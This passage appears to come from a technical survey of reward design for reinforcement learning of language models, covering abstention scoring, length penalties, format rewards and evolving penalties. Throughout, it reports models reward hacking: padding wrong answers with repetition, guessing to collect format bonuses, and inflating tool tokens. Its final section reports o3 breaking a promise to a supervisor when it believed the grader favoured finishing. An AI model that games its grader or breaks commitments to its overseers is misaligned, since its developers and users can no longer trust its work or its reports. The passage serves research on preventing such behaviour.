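| Granite-3.3-2B, medical exams | 48% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 41% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 34% | 83% |

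The two models that started above 50% accuracy declined at most a quarter of the questions, and the three that started below it declined more than half. This pattern did not hold when Wei and colleagues gave abstentions a score of 0.5. That raised the threshold to 75%, well above Llama's starting accuracy, yet the model declined only 34% of the questions.

Frequent abstention also differs from the collapse that Che and colleagues describe. All five models in the table finished with more right answers than wrong ones, so they scored better than a model that declines everything. In a collapse, the score stays near zero even though the model could raise it by answering questions it knows. A rising reward curve is consistent with either case, so to tell them apart, developers need to track how often the model answers and sometimes force it to answer the questions it declines.

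### Reporting confidence instead of declining

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model must answer every question and report its confidence c, a number between 0 and 1. Once the model is in use, the software compares c with the threshold and replaces low-confidence answers with "I don't know". The operator can then change the threshold without retraining the model.

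The confidence report receives a Brier score, 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the chance of a right answer is q, the expected score is

1 − (c − q)² − q(1 − q)

The expected reward is highest when the reported confidence c equals q, the probability that the answer is right, so the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. If the model has a 70% chance of being right, reporting 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.79, while reporting 1 gives 0.70. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to c is 2(q − c), which shrinks only as c approaches q. The model doesn't choose between answering and declining, so learning can't stop because it has come to always make the same choice.

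With the Brier score alone, a model could earn more by giving worse answers to hard questions. A model that has a 30% chance of being right and reports a confidence of 0.3 earns 0.79 on average, but one that is always wrong and reports a confidence of 0 earns 1. Adding a reward of α for a right answer prevents this if α is above 1. With α at 2, the same two models earn 1.39 and 1.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, also combine a reward for correctness with a Brier score for reported confidence. They prove that the best policy under their reward is both accurate and well calibrated, so its reported confidence matches how often it is right. To reach such a policy, Che and colleagues require correctness to have more weight than the Brier score. With equal weights, a model that honestly reports its chance q of being right earns 1 + q² on average. This still favours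 accuracy, but the slope is zero at q = 0, so a model that is always wrong and reports zero confidence has no incentive to improve.

They tested an α of 2 on the same training mix. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of answers that cleared the confidence threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run with the 7-billion-parameter model, 98% of answers cleared the threshold and accuracy reached 94%. Abstention had vanished from the training task, so this comparison shows that the method avoids the collapse, but not that it beats a well-chosen three-score reward on ordinary data.

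A simulation by Che and colleagues shows that the Brier score is not enough if part of the learning signal is missing. They made the score constant for all reported confidence below the threshold of 0.75, so lowering its confidence further did not improve the model's score. On questions the model should have declined, its reported confidence settled at 0.7499.

In these tests, a small linear function estimated each language model's confidence from its internal state after the model processed the question. With the smaller model, this estimate limited how many good answers cleared the threshold. Che and colleagues did not test confidence reports written as text. They advise against dividing by the group's standard deviation when training on the Brier score, because that makes honest reports only approximately optimal.

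## Where in a response the penalty falls

A reward table sets how much a bad response is penalized, but it doesn't specify which tokens the penalty applies to. GRPO applies it to all of them. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens of sound algebra, then gets stuck and repeats one sentence until it reaches the length limit. The verifier finds no answer, so the response scores 0. If other responses in the group scored higher, the update discourages the algebra along with the repetition.

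The penalty may even reduce the probability of the algebra more than that of the repetition. A penalty barely changes the probability of a token the model is nearly certain of, and a model that is repeating itself is nearly certain of each next token.

Over many samples these errors tend to cancel, because similar algebra also appears in responses that score well. Designers can reduce the number of samples needed by attaching the penalty to the tokens at fault. Each token's update then counts only the rewards at that token and later, so tokens after the fault are not penalized for it. Tokens before the fault are still penalized, but a discount factor γ below 1 multiplies the penalty by γ for each token of distance. For an agent, designers can score each action separately. A penalty that grows as the response nears the length limit still applies to the whole response.

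### What a truncated output reveals

A response that stops at the limit usually contains no answer, so its score carries no information about the reasoning. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, write the accuracy on a prompt as a product:

accuracy = share of responses that finish × accuracy of the responses that finish

If 60% of responses finish and half of those are right, accuracy is 30%. The model can reach 36% by finishing 72% of its responses without reasoning any better, or by still finishing 60% and getting 60% of those right.

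He et al. tracked both factors in a 7-billion-parameter model that already wrote long solutions to maths problems. At the start of training, their limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off roughly 40% of its responses. Over the first 100 updates, overall accuracy rose because the model finished more often, but accuracy among finished responses fell sharply and later recovered only slightly. Part of that fall may have occurred because the responses that newly fit within the limit were probably to harder problems.

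### DAPO's gradual length penalty

The developers of *DAPO* suspected that a flat penalty on truncated outputs confused their model, so they first tried leaving these outputs out of the update. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 30% to 36%, and training became more stable. They then added a penalty that grows with length. If L is the length of a response, M the maximum and C the width of the penalty zone, it is

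0, if L ≤ M − C

(M − C − L)/C, if M − C < L ≤ M

−1, if L > M

*DAPO* sets M to 20,480 tokens and C to 4,096, so the penalty begins at 16,384. It adds to a score of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else:

| Length in tokens | Length penalty | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 17,408 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −1.25 |
| 18,432 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20,480 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

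A correct answer that uses the whole allowance still scores higher than a short wrong one. A truncated output without an answer scores −2 by this formula, a penalty ratio of 0.5. Inside the penalty zone, 82 extra tokens lower the reward as much as losing one percentage point of accuracy.

A flat length penalty treats responses of 2,000 and 20,000 tokens alike if both are under the limit, and the reward drops suddenly at the limit. A gradual penalty can give two correct answers in the same group different scores, so the update can favour the shorter one before either reaches the limit. All the tokens in a response still get the same advantage.

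The gradual penalty raised accuracy from 38% to 41%. *DAPO* added its techniques one at a time, so this gain was measured on a system that already had the filter and a looser limit on probability increases. The paper does not compare the gradual penalty with a flat one. Its evidence against flat penalties is the earlier rise from 30% to 36%.

*DAPO* also removes GRPO's division by response length, as do He and colleagues. This gives longer responses more total weight, so a truncated output of 20,480 tokens has ten times the total weight of a finished one of 2,048 tokens with an advantage of the same size.

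### Leaving truncated outputs out of the update

He and colleagues tested this kind of exclusion and came to the opposite conclusion. They compared three treatments of truncated outputs, which scored 0 like wrong answers. One kept them in the update. Another removed them before computing the group's mean and standard deviation. The last included them in that calculation but then set their own advantages to zero. For a group of eight with three right answers, two wrong ones and three truncated outputs, the advantages are:

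| Treatment | Right | Wrong | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Mask before normalization | +0.82 | −1.22 | 0 |
| Mask after normalization | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0 |

Masking before normalization made finished responses more accurate, but the share of truncated outputs rose steadily and overall training accuracy fell. He et al. consider this a form of reward hacking.

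This happens because, apart from the division by the standard deviation, the update follows the gradient of accuracy among finished responses and ignores how many finish. A model can raise that accuracy by hitting the length limit on problems it would get wrong, and it receives no penalty for the truncation. Masking after normalization leaves some pressure to finish, because the advantages of the finished responses in the table add up to +2.32 instead of zero. In the experiment, this method's results fell between those of the other two treatments.

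When He and colleagues tested the three models with a limit of 32,000 tokens, where truncation is rare, all had the same accuracy on AIME 2024, but the model trained without a mask used far fewer tokens. In their main maths run, which also had no mask, the first stage of training cut the average response from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 at similar accuracy.

A model that has learned to be brief can still learn to think at length later. In a separate comparison, one model had a limit of 16,000 tokens throughout training, and another had a limit of 8,000 for the first 540 updates and 16,000 after that. Both reached about 60% on AIME 2024, and the staged run saved around 100 hours over 1,000 updates. Its responses grew longer as soon as the limit rose.

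Differences between the starting models may explain much of the disagreement with *DAPO*. He and colleagues began with a model that had already learned to reason at length from another model's solutions, and it could evidently use less than half as many tokens without losing accuracy. *DAPO* began with a base model that still had to learn to reason at length, so discouraging its longest attempts could do more harm. Neither team ran its experiment on the other's kind of model.

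### A flat penalty that stabilized training

Hou, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *T1*, had better experience with a flat penalty. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0, but any response that was too long, repetitive or garbled scored −1. These are the results for a 14-billion-parameter model on a benchmark of 500 maths problems:

| Update | Too long, with penalty | Too long, without | Accuracy, with penalty | Accuracy, without |
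|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0% | 0% | 78.6% | 79.0% |
| 80 | 2.6% | 4.1% | 80.1% | 79.2% |
| 120 | 1.6% | 16.3% | 81.2% | 76.4% |

Without the penalty, responses began to grow explosively after about 100 updates. The rule covered repetition and garbled text as well as length, so the table can't show which part helped. The table also compares the penalty with no special penalty, not with leaving those responses out of the update.

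The content of truncated outputs probably matters more than how they are scored. A flat penalty usually punishes bad behaviour if most of the outputs are loops and gibberish, but it is mostly noise if most are sound reasoning cut off by the length limit.

### Masking only some truncated outputs

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, try to separate these cases. They train models to write programs and set a response's advantage to zero only if it meets four conditions:

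- It reached the maximum length.
- It is correct or incomplete, so the model has not submitted a wrong program.
- Its last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before them, which rules out some simple loops.
- A random draw selects it, with a probability that the designer sets.

The mask is applied after normalization, so truncated outputs still affect the advantages of the other outputs. An output that loops keeps its negative advantage if the loop's period divides evenly into 128 tokens, but the comparison can miss a loop with a period of, for example, 50 tokens.

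More masking made responses grow faster and settle closer to the limit, though masking 30% of the eligible outputs produced about the same growth as masking all of them. Masking also changed the shape of the accuracy curve, which rose quickly, declined and then levelled off. With heavier masking, accuracy peaked sooner and at a lower level, possibly because the model's responses also lost diversity sooner.

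The conditional mask led to higher final accuracy than either no mask or a complete one. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with the full method scored 37.7%, against 35.9% for a baseline modelled on *DAPO*. When the token limit in testing was twice that in training, the scores were 38.7% and 36.3%. The full method also sets the sampling temperature based on the diversity of the model's outputs, so these gains can't be attributed to the mask alone.

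Li and colleagues disagree with He and colleagues about short limits early in training. In their runs, a low initial limit reduced length and diversity, and the effect persisted after they raised the limit. The longer a model had trained under the low limit, the less it recovered. One team worked on maths with a model that already reasoned at length, and the other on programming with models tuned to follow instructions, so whether a staged limit does harm may depend on the setting.

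### Scores that depend on length throughout

A designer can also make the score depend on length from the first token. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on long solutions, then trained it with a score of 1 for a right answer and no length term. The model's responses grew until they hit the length limit, and training accuracy eventually dropped to near zero. The share of overlong responses leveled off below 100%, probably because truncated outputs still scored less than right answers.

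Their replacement moves along half a cosine wave between two endpoints. If s is the score at length zero and e the score at the limit M, a response of length L gets

e + ½(s − e)(1 + cos(πL/M))

For right answers s is 2 and e is 1, and for wrong answers s is −10 and e is 0. A response that reaches the limit scores −10. With their limit of 14,336 tokens, that gives:

| Length in tokens | Right answer | Wrong answer |
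|---|---|---|
| 3,584 | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 7,168 | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 10,752 | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| Limit reached | −10 | −10 |

Short right answers score highest and short wrong answers score badly, which pushes the model to keep thinking when it is unsure. Suppose it has an answer after 7,168 tokens and can either stop there or continue until just before the limit. If the extra thinking would not change the answer, stopping early has the higher expected score only when the answer is more than 91% likely to be right. Yeo and colleagues describe this effect as trained risk aversion.

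Response length and training accuracy became more stable, and benchmark results improved. But reversing the slope for right answers, so that longer ones scored more, made length grow explosively.

### Charging the repeated tokens

With enough training, the model learned an easier way to avoid the heavy penalty for short wrong answers, which was padding its responses to hard problems with repetition. In the table, lengthening a wrong answer from 3,584 to 10,752 tokens gains 7.1 points, or about 0.001 per token, even if the reasoning is no better.

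Yeo and colleagues countered this by penalizing the repeated text. Their program scans the response for 40-token sequences that have appeared before and gives each token in a repeated sequence a reward of −0.05, but does not penalize the first occurrence. The penalty for a repeated token is about fifty times the reward it earns as padding.

In one study, penalizing the repeated tokens worked better than giving the whole response a single penalty, presumably because it showed where the repetition was. The repetition penalty also worked better with its own discount factor. The study used PPO, which allows rewards at individual tokens, and changed PPO's advantage formula so that the repetition penalty and the score for the answer could be discounted at different rates.

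Discounting the penalty helps because the total can otherwise grow too large. If a response contains 1,000 repeated tokens in a row and there is no discount, every earlier token receives the full 50-point penalty, which far outweighs the difference in score between a right and a wrong answer. The table shows the penalty under three discount factors, along with the benchmark results when the score for the answer had no discount.

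| Repetition discount | Charge at the start of the loop | Charge 1,000 tokens earlier | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 55.7% | 5.0% | 25.7% | 34.5% |
| 0.999 | 31.6 | 11.6 | 58.0% | 4.6% | 26.0% | 36.5% |
| 0.99 | 5.0 | 0.0002 | 57.8% | 3.8% | 24.5% | 33.3% |

The moderate discount was best on three of the four benchmarks, but the strongest discount did worse than no discount on three. Targeting a penalty precisely can therefore confine it to too few tokens. Once the model is in a loop, each next token is almost certain, and a penalty barely changes its probability. The penalty may need to extend back to earlier tokens, where the model could still have taken a different path.

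The score for the answer needed to reach much further back in the response. When Yeo and colleagues set both discounts to 0.99, accuracy on MATH-500 was 47.9%, below the 50.4% of the model before reinforcement learning. At that setting, almost none of the score reaches a step 1,000 tokens before the answer, even if the solution depends on that step. The model began to abandon approaches that did not succeed quickly.

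### Penalties for single actions

An agent's episode consists of several responses, each ending in an action. The environment rejects an invalid action immediately, so the designer knows which response contained it.

In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on household tasks, online shopping, puzzles and two games. Success scores 10, failure −10 and an unclear result 0, and each invalid action subtracts 0.5. Since success and failure are 20 points apart, one invalid action lowers the expected score as much as a drop of 2.5 percentage points in the chance of success. In the household tasks, which allow ten turns, an agent that made an invalid action on every turn would lose 5 points. By contrast, in Huang and Ontañón's strategy game, an agent under the harshest penalty could lose several times the reward for success.

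*MAGE* also penalizes length. The penalty rises from 0 at half the maximum length to 1 at the limit, whereas *DAPO*'s applies only in the last fifth. In the poker game, the penalty is doubled and the limit is 4,096 tokens, so a response of 3,072 tokens loses 1 point, as much as two invalid actions. The ablations vary other parts of the method, so they don't show whether these values are good. Yang and colleagues subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so a 0.5-point penalty stays at 0.5 points.

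### Small per-step scores in a large pool

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how the division can affect small scores on single steps. The agents carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based environment. Success scored 10 and failure 0, with a penalty of 0.1 for each invalid action. At each step the agent also predicted what it would observe next, and it received 0.1 times the change in its prediction accuracy since the previous step. Over a whole episode these prediction rewards add up to at most 0.1, or 1% of the score for success.

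The software, however, normalized scores across steps instead of episodes, so four episodes of up to 50 steps each form a pool of up to 200 scores. When all four episodes fail, the only differences in the pool come from the small per-step scores, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges these differences. The largest possible advantage also rises from 1.5 in a pool of four scores to about 14 in a pool of 200.

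Suppose two of 200 steps contain an invalid action and the rewards are otherwise equal. When advantages are divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, each of those two steps gets an advantage of −9.95, whether the penalty is 0.1 or 10. In groups where every episode failed, Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9 in either direction, compared with about 0.1 without the division. Reducing the prediction reward to a tenth changed neither the advantages nor the outcome.

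These are the success rates late in training for a 4-billion-parameter model:

| Per-step reward | Treatment of advantages | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary GRPO | 49.5% |
| Prediction | Ordinary GRPO | 1.0% |
| Prediction | Groups with no success dropped | 39.6% |
| Prediction | No division by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| None | No division by the standard deviation | 52.6% |
| Random, with the same variance | Ordinary GRPO | 23.4% |

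When trained with the prediction reward and ordinary GRPO, the agent eventually predicted its observations perfectly but completed no tasks. It had settled into situations where nothing surprising happened, the "dark room" of the title. Random rewards did serious damage but did not cause a complete collapse, so the collapse also depended on the agent's ability to influence the reward.

The invalid-action penalty did not cause the collapse, because the ordinary GRPO runs had the same penalty and kept learning. It may still have hurt performance. In a later test on 140 tasks, the model trained with neither the prediction reward nor the division succeeded 57.9% of the time, compared with an average of 44.1% for three ordinary GRPO runs. However, this compares one run with three, and removing the division does more than shrink the penalty.

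### When tool calls fall apart

An agent can also stop following the required format when no penalty applies to malformed actions. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, trained two small models on tasks that require several calls to software tools. Each attempt could last up to 30 turns. It scored 1 if both the final state of the system and the sequence of calls were acceptable, and 0 otherwise, so malformed, wrong and missing calls all led to the same score.

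The models' outputs fell into four kinds: proper tool calls, proper text replies, text with stray pieces of tool-call markup, and collapsed outputs. Early in the run with Qwen2.5-1.5B, most outputs were of the first two kinds. Then stray markup began to appear in ordinary replies. By the end, most outputs were little more than the marker that opens a tool call, followed immediately by the marker that ends the turn.

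Hao and colleagues trace this to the growing probabilities of a few control tokens, and they argue that the model had not lost the underlying ability. Their best evidence comes from a second benchmark, which they ran in two formats. In the format used for training, the collapsed model scored 0%, compared with 31.6% before training. In a different format it scored 24.75%, almost as high as the 26.0% it scored before training.

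A single score for a whole attempt fits this account. Every successful attempt contains these markers many times, and the update reinforces all of them, whether or not they are in the right place. The reward also cannot help the model recover once every attempt in a group fails, because such a group produces no update.

Their remedy was to alternate reinforcement learning with training on correct solutions to the tasks that the model had failed in every attempt. Such examples give a target for each token, which is the most precise placement possible. One version added written reviews of the model's attempts. The table shows average success on four sets of tasks:

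| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| GRPO | 0% | 1.5% |
| Examples only | 16.75% | 20.0% |
| Examples, then GRPO | 17.25% | 0% |
| Alternating | 20.0% | 23.25% |
| Alternating, with reviews | 25.75% | 19.5% |

Training on examples before GRPO prevented collapse in one model but not the other. Hao and colleagues attribute the other model's collapse to an empty reasoning block that appeared in the GRPO prompts but not in the examples.

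They conclude that examples control structure in a way that scores alone cannot. But they tried only one reward, which scored malformed calls the same as any other failure. A small penalty at the malformed call itself would have provided a training signal against it even when every attempt failed. Examples also hurt performance on the second benchmark's unfamiliar format, where the two alternating versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 8.75% and 12.0%, less than half the score of the model that had collapsed.

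## How models exploit penalties and format rules

Models sometimes find ways to raise their scores without doing the task better, which researchers call reward hacking. Qwen did this when it produced a single diagram for every business process, as did the models that declined every question and the model that padded wrong answers with repeated text. In other cases, different parts of the reward made the exploit possible, so the remedies also differ.

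### A format reward that made guessing safe

He, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *FrameThinker*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long videos. The model first sees a few frames from across the video. In each turn, it writes its reasoning and one action: request frames from a chosen stretch, look up the frame number for a given time, or answer the question. The researchers taught it this syntax with 2,392 examples, then trained it with GRPO.

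One team initially included a format reward about as large as the reward for a correct answer. The number of actions the model took fell quickly early in training. Their explanation is that answering at once, even at random, reliably earned the format reward, while requesting frames risked a format error and a score of zero.

The size of the format reward can change which behaviour scores best. For example, suppose a correct answer earns 1, and a model that guesses immediately always uses the right format and is correct 30% of the time. If the model requests frames instead, it makes a format error in 25% of attempts, which score 0, and answers correctly in 60% of the others.

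| Format reward | Average score, guessing | Average score, requesting frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.20 |

When the format reward is above 0.6, guessing scores higher than requesting frames, although it gives fewer correct answers. If the model stopped making format errors, requesting frames would again score higher, with 1.6 against 1.3 at a format reward of 1. But a model that has switched to guessing no longer gets the practice at requesting frames that would remove those errors. Huang and Ontañón's game agents had a similar problem when they stopped trying to harvest.

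He, Qu and colleagues solved the problem by dropping the format reward. An invalid action already ended the attempt, so the model could no longer earn the reward for a correct answer. They compared a large format reward with none, so a small one might have been harmless. In the example, requesting frames still scores better with a format reward of 0.2.

### A validity rule with a gap

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained two base models on maths, with 104 billion and one trillion parameters. The reward was the sum of a correctness score and a format score, each 0 or 1. They compared two format rules on the smaller model. The loose rule required only tags around the reasoning, while the strict rule also required tags around the answer, followed by the token that ends a response.

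Under the loose rule, responses quickly grew longer but the reward didn't rise. The researchers read the raw text and found that the model kept generating garbled text after giving its answer. The strict rule gave credit only to responses that ended properly, and the rapid growth stopped.

Tang and colleagues describe this as an exploit, but the reward stayed flat, which suggests that the garbled text didn't increase it. The text wasn't penalized either, because the format check accepted anything after the answer. The growth may have been caused by how the update weighted tokens. As in *DAPO*, the update in the first stage of training didn't divide by response length, so each garbled token after a correct answer added as much weight as a token of the solution.

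In another of their experiments, responses grew much longer without the division but stayed the same length with it, which supports this explanation. A run with both the loose format rule and the division would show whether the rule or the weighting was the main cause.

### Breaking the format when failure pays

A model normally has little reason to hide a correct answer from the verifier, unless it is being trained to produce wrong answers. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a model to write convincing but incorrect solutions to maths problems. They used these solutions as bad examples when training other models, which learned to prefer correct solutions over them.

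If the reward depended only on the verifier marking the answer wrong, the model could earn it by leaving out the answer box. The verifier would find no answer and count the response as wrong, even if the reasoning was correct. Leaving out the box is much easier than writing a plausible solution with a subtle mistake.

To prevent this, Di and colleagues awarded 1 point to a wrong answer in the right format, plus bonuses for plausible reasoning. A correct answer received only a bonus for the quality of its reasoning, and any output with a broken format received −1. When a model is trained to produce wrong answers, invalid outputs have to score below both correct and wrong answers.

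One format check has five rules, including exactly one pair of reasoning tags and a non-empty answer box after the reasoning. A language model must also confirm that the response contains real mathematical work, because the model being trained could otherwise satisfy the formal rules by putting an arbitrary number in the box.

In an ablation, Di and colleagues removed the format score and used the resulting solutions to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model's average over five maths benchmarks fell from 33.3% to 31.5%, whereas it rose to 34.5% when the format score was included. They attribute the drop to broken formats, but they don't report how often the model broke the format, so the ablation supports their explanation only indirectly.

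### Bonuses for using a tool

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, added five tokens to a vision model's vocabulary, each standing for an operation such as drawing a line or marking a region. The model doesn't produce an actual drawing. The token only marks a step in its reasoning. A response earned a bonus if it contained at least one of these tokens and the answer was correct, and it lost points if it contained too many. The researchers then removed parts of the reward one at a time and measured accuracy on BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception:

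| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full reward | 51.3% |
| Without the format reward | 50.0% |
| Without the length penalty | 49.2% |
| Without the penalty for too many operation tokens | 47.0% |

Without the last penalty, the model wrote up to 18.7 operation tokens per response, compared with an average of 4.8 normally. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model was collecting the bonus, but by their description, a response gets the same bonus for one token as for many.

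Another possible explanation is the training method, which includes an extra term that applies each response's advantage specifically to the operation tokens. When a correct response earns the bonus, this term reinforces all of its operation tokens, including the unnecessary ones. A penalty for overuse would help in either case, but if this explanation is right, weakening the extra term might also work.

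He, Qu and colleagues tried several bonuses for actions. When they rewarded actions regardless of the final answer, the model sometimes repeated the same simple action in a loop or attempted several in one turn, and its reasoning turned into repetitive text. Giving the bonus only when the final answer was correct prevented this collapse.

However, the model still took actions that made no sense. For example, it might decide in its reasoning to look at one part of the video and then request frames from another. If the answer happened to be correct, the bonus reinforced the mistake. The researchers therefore added a program that checks whether the actions are consistent with the reasoning and with each other, and a response that fails scores 0. The check also improved accuracy.

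In another test, the model received a bonus for each additional turn. It took more turns at first, but training then became unstable and its reasoning broke down into meaningless statements. This happened even when only correct answers earned the bonus.

Giving a per-turn bonus only when the answer is correct doesn't remove the incentive to take useless turns. Suppose a wrong answer scores 0 and a correct answer scores 1, plus 0.1 for each turn after the first. A model that takes two turns and is right 60% of the time averages 0.66. If it takes ten turns and is right only 40% of the time, it averages 0.76.

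### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that avoids this problem. Let s be the state before a step and s′ the state after it. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to every state, and adds this reward at each step:

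F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. By the theorem, a policy is optimal with this extra reward exactly when it is optimal without it. Conversely, for any extra reward that doesn't have this form, there are tasks in which no policy is optimal both with and without it.

The proof that the best policy stays the same rests on a cancellation. Over a response of T steps, the potentials of all the intermediate states cancel, and the discounted total is

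γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(starting state)

If the potential Φ is zero at the end of a response, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(starting state). This total is the same for every response to a prompt, so it can't change which one scores best.

This requires a fixed potential that depends only on the state. The formula must use the same γ as the rest of the reward, and the potential must be zero whenever the task ends. A positive potential on well-formatted final states acts as a format bonus.

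An ordinary format bonus fails the last condition because the model keeps the bonus. In the video example, a format reward of 1 adds 1 to the average score for guessing but only 0.75 to the average for requesting frames, so guessing, which had the lower average, now has the higher one. A potential-based version could give the model 1 point for a well-formed request but would have to take the point back by the end of the response. The same principle prevents a model from gaining reward by going in circles. Ng and colleagues recall a simulated bicycle that earned rewards for approaching a goal but lost nothing for moving away, so it learned to ride in small circles.

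The theorem is of limited use in many language-model runs. If GRPO gives each response a single undiscounted score, a potential-based bonus adds the same constant to every response's score in the group, which leaves the advantages unchanged. Such a bonus can speed up learning only if the algorithm uses rewards at individual steps or tokens. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy.

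### Adding penalties as exploits appear

Designers can't always predict which behaviours a reward will encourage, especially when another model estimates the quality of each response. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dynalize, a method that adds penalties during training.

They trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on two separate tasks: replying to patients as a counsellor and writing short stories. For each task, a reward model trained on human preferences scored the responses. Every five steps, a large language model read 32 recent responses along with their scores. It looked for flaws in the high-scoring ones and could add one new penalty to a list. A smaller model then checked every response against the list, and the training reward became

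reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

The table shows scores on outside benchmarks, which use a scale of 1 to 6 for counselling and 0 to 100 for writing. "End" is the average over steps 150 to 200.

| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, end | Writing, best | Writing, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

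Without the penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while benchmark performance declined. The responses also became more alike. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic". With Dynalize, "Okay" also spread until a penalty applied to it.

Part of the counselling gain may come from overlap between the benchmark and the penalties. One of the benchmark's five criteria is whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases, which is close to what many of the penalties target. At the end of training, Dynalize led by 1.14 points on this criterion and by an average of 0.29 on the other four. Stopping the ordinary run at its best point would also have recovered 0.30 of the 0.45-point overall difference, but the developers would have needed the outside benchmark to know when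 to stop.

### Penalties that had to return

Dynalize removes a penalty when none of the sampled responses in a step trigger it. This keeps the list of penalties shorter, but it can remove a penalty because the model has learned to avoid it. In the writing run, a penalty for excessive length entered the list at step 25, later dropped out, and returned at step 45. The reward model had not changed, so long stories probably earned higher rewards again once the penalty was gone.

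This was the only one of the 15 writing penalties to return under the same name, but the counselling list suggests that behaviours can also return in other forms. Five of its 20 penalties, added between steps 25 and 177, concern explanations of psychology or techniques that the patient didn't ask for. The method includes a check for duplicates, so the model may have found variants that the existing wording didn't cover. The check may also have missed some overlaps, in which case a response could lose 0.5 points several times for one unwanted explanation.

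Baldo and colleagues also tried to fix the reward model itself. They added about 15,000 pairs of responses to its original 30,000 training examples. In each new pair, the preferred response triggered no penalties and the other triggered at least one. When they trained a new policy with the revised reward model, the reward score again rose while benchmark performance eventually fell. Most of the exploits differed from the earlier ones.

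Dynalize therefore helped more than correcting the known faults in advance did. But it can only penalize a behaviour after the model has started to show it, and a language model has to do an extra check on every response.

### The case for a minimal reward

Hu and colleagues argue against any such additions. They say that a 1-or-0 reward like theirs can't be hacked, while more complicated rewards are unnecessary and may make hacking possible. They base this comparison on preliminary experiments, for which they give no figures.

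A minimal reward removes some exploits, because a model can't collect a bonus for format or extra turns if neither bonus exists. But the reward is still only as reliable as its verifier, as the collapse under Egashira and colleagues' "python" rule showed. Hu and colleagues reduced this risk by excluding problems that their verifier couldn't judge reliably, such as proofs. Counselling and story writing have no comparable test of correctness, so this kind of reward isn't available for them.

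Experiments on format rules also had differing results, with removal of the format reward helping in *FrameThinker* and a stricter format rule helping in *Ring-Zero*. One difference is that the video system in *FrameThinker* already ended an attempt after an invalid action, so invalid actions had a consequence even without the format reward. In *Ring-Zero*, nothing discouraged the model from adding text after its answer until the researchers added a rule about how a response must end.

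### Models that follow the grader

A model can learn all of these exploits without recognizing that it is being graded. Training can make a phrase or habit more common because it raises the score, even if the model cannot tell why it does. In 2026, researchers began to measure whether models also learn to work out what the grader rewards and act on it.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This is hard to observe directly, because a model that follows the grader and one that follows its developers behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

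In one experiment, researchers gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs by training them on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

The models were saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The table shows how often each broke the promise:

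| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The documents may have had other effects too, since both sets made the earlier version break its promise much less often. But those effects can't easily explain the large difference between the two copies of the later version. On 14 coding evaluations, o3 also increasingly followed the coding style the grader preferred rather than the one users or developers preferred.

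Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, it raised the average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

A reward-seeking model could respond to a new penalty by changing only what it expects the grader to check. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against a bad behaviour may then generalize poorly. The model could avoid the behaviour where it expects a penalty and continue it elsewhere.

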